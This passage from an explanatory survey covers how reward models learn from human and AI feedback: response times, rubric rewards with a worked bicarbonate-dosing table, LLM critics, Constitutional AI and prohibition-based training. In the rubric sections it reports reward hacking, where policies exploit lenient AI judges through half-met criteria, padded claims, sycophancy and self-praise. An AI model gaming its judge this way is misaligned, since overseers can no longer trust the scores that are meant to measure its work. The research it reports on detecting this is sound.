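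The experiment also tracked people's eyes. For a given difference, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as the increase from one of the experiment's three steps in quality. Gaze could therefore help reveal the defaults in Xing's model, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

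Response times have been less useful for text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranked each annotator's comparisons by speed, so that slow readers were not compared with fast ones, and trained the reward model to give larger gaps to faster choices. The method did poorly on MultiPref, the data set with four annotators per pair. The annotators also had to grade their preferences and give reasons, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference. Using the grades instead raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

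Using agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points. The reward model then needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training, but each pair needed several annotators. The method also assumes that disagreement means a weak preference, which is wrong for the MultiPref pairs on which people had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Using speed to find differences that people miss has a more basic problem. In the drift-diffusion model, response time depends on the difference a person perceives. Someone who does not notice a dangerous dose would take as long as someone comparing two equally safe answers, and the developer would again conclude that the answers were close. The experiment with the bars avoided this problem because everything relevant was in plain view.

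### Criteria, reasons and rubrics

If annotators judge accuracy, safety and tone separately, the data can show that one answer was safer but worse in tone. Annotators can also mark the wrong words or write a criticism. In the dosage example, a mark on "thirty" would identify exactly what the model should change. Lambert notes that such feedback gives a richer signal but complicates data collection, and that researchers have explored it less than comparisons.

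A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions:

1. A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric. It labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
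3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against each item.
4. A program adds the weights of the items that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. This gives a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the imbalance too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the training weights to two invented answers. The long answer includes the patient's data and the calculation, calls the case severe, and recommends all 780 units without a warning. The short answer recommends 150 units and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

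| Rubric item | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the case is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | First half only | No |
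| Does not give the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The short answer gets 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge gives the long answer 0.32. A lenient judge who accepts the two half-met items gives it 0.51, so training then favours the long answer, with its dangerous dose. The rubric recorded the criteria separately, but the weighted sum combined them into a single score, so correct arithmetic can make up for a dangerous recommendation. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the dose criterion a much larger weight or withhold all reward from answers that fail it. The rubric's author therefore makes the trade-off that an annotator would otherwise make, though others can read and dispute it.

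Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating, instead of using fixed weights. A policy trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only the reference answer. Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%, so a model can apparently write useful rubrics if it has a good answer to work from. But HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing.

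That judge is easy to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its decisions. On medical questions, among the items that the policy had just started to get credit for, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of an item's two requirements, as the lenient judge does above.

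A better judge did not solve the whole problem. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts in this work, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, and describes another method that randomly leaves out some rubric items at each step so that the list varies during training.

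### Help with finding mistakes

More detailed forms do not help annotators who miss the mistake in the first place. In Xing's model, these annotators need something that raises the attention multiplier. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested one option in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained language models to criticize code, and people compared these criticisms with those by human reviewers. For naturally occurring bugs in a model's code, people preferred the model's criticism 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did.

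But the models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

False alarms matter most when real mistakes are rare. If 10% of programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports one in 80% of those programs and in 20% of the rest, then out of 1,000 programs it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180. An annotator who trusts every report will reject more good programs than bad ones. An annotator who checks the reports can still benefit, because checking a specific claim is usually easier than searching a whole program. But the annotator must be able to check the claim, which gets harder as the work becomes more specialised.

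### Written principles

AI feedback uses a model instead of a human annotator to make individual comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. These judgments replaced human labels for harm, but the labels for helpfulness still came from human comparisons. The second stage still fitted a single score to comparisons, so it did not avoid the losses this involves.

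Written principles have the advantage that people can read them and argue about them. People still have to use their judgement to write the principles, decide what to do when they conflict, and check whether the judge applies them sensibly. The judge also adds its own biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the ways policies exploit AI judges. A principle such as "be respectful" leaves a lot to interpretation, and the judge's interpretation comes partly from its pretraining.

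Developers can also train a model on the reasons behind the principles. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its misconduct almost disappeared in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

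This is encouraging evidence that explanations can teach more than examples of the right behaviour, but it does not show that they usually do. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is a general assessment rather than an experimental result, but it comes from the company that has probably relied most on written principles. Developers therefore need to test a model in situations quite unlike its training, even if it can explain the principles well.

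### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. What makes an answer better depends on the reader and on many qualities that affect one another, and a comparison leaves most of this out. An answer either breaks a prohibition such as "do not invent citations" or does not, so a yes-or-no label can record the judgment completely. Each new prohibition rules out more answers without readmitting any. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

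*Via Negativa* is a position paper with no new experiments, but it cites several methods that train mainly on bad examples. In one, penalising wrong solutions to mathematical problems worked about as well as PPO. This is weaker support than it seems, because a final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, whereas medical advice can contain no errors and still be useless.

The argument for prohibitions only partly holds for the bicarbonate question. "Do not give the full dose without a warning" is a useful rule, and a judge can check it more reliably than the overall quality of the answer. But the right dose depends on the patient, so the rule still depends on context. The reply "See a doctor" breaks no prohibition, but it does not answer the question. The developer could add "do not leave out the recommended dose", but that is a requirement phrased as a prohibition. Prohibitions can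 also conflict: following both "do not leave out a known risk" and "do not bury the reader in warnings" requires the same compromise as a preference between a thorough answer and a short one.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, facts and logic. The most serious objection to this combination is that training on the preferences can favor bad answers that the prohibitions miss. Suppose that half of a base policy's answers are bad and that prohibitions rule out nine-tenths of the bad ones. Bad answers then make up 9% of those that remain. But if they score 1 point higher for helpfulness than the good ones, training with a KL weight of 0.2 multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148. With the same prohibitions in place, 94% of the trained policy's answers are bad.

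Prohibitions are still worth collecting. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied rewarded responses almost entirely for what they included, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* lists negative constraints among the measures that can reduce this kind of exploitation. A good prohibition may be easier to label than a preference, but someone has to think of it first. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall items from their rubrics left their model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics could not anticipate the mistakes that mattered, and that doing so often requires human experts.
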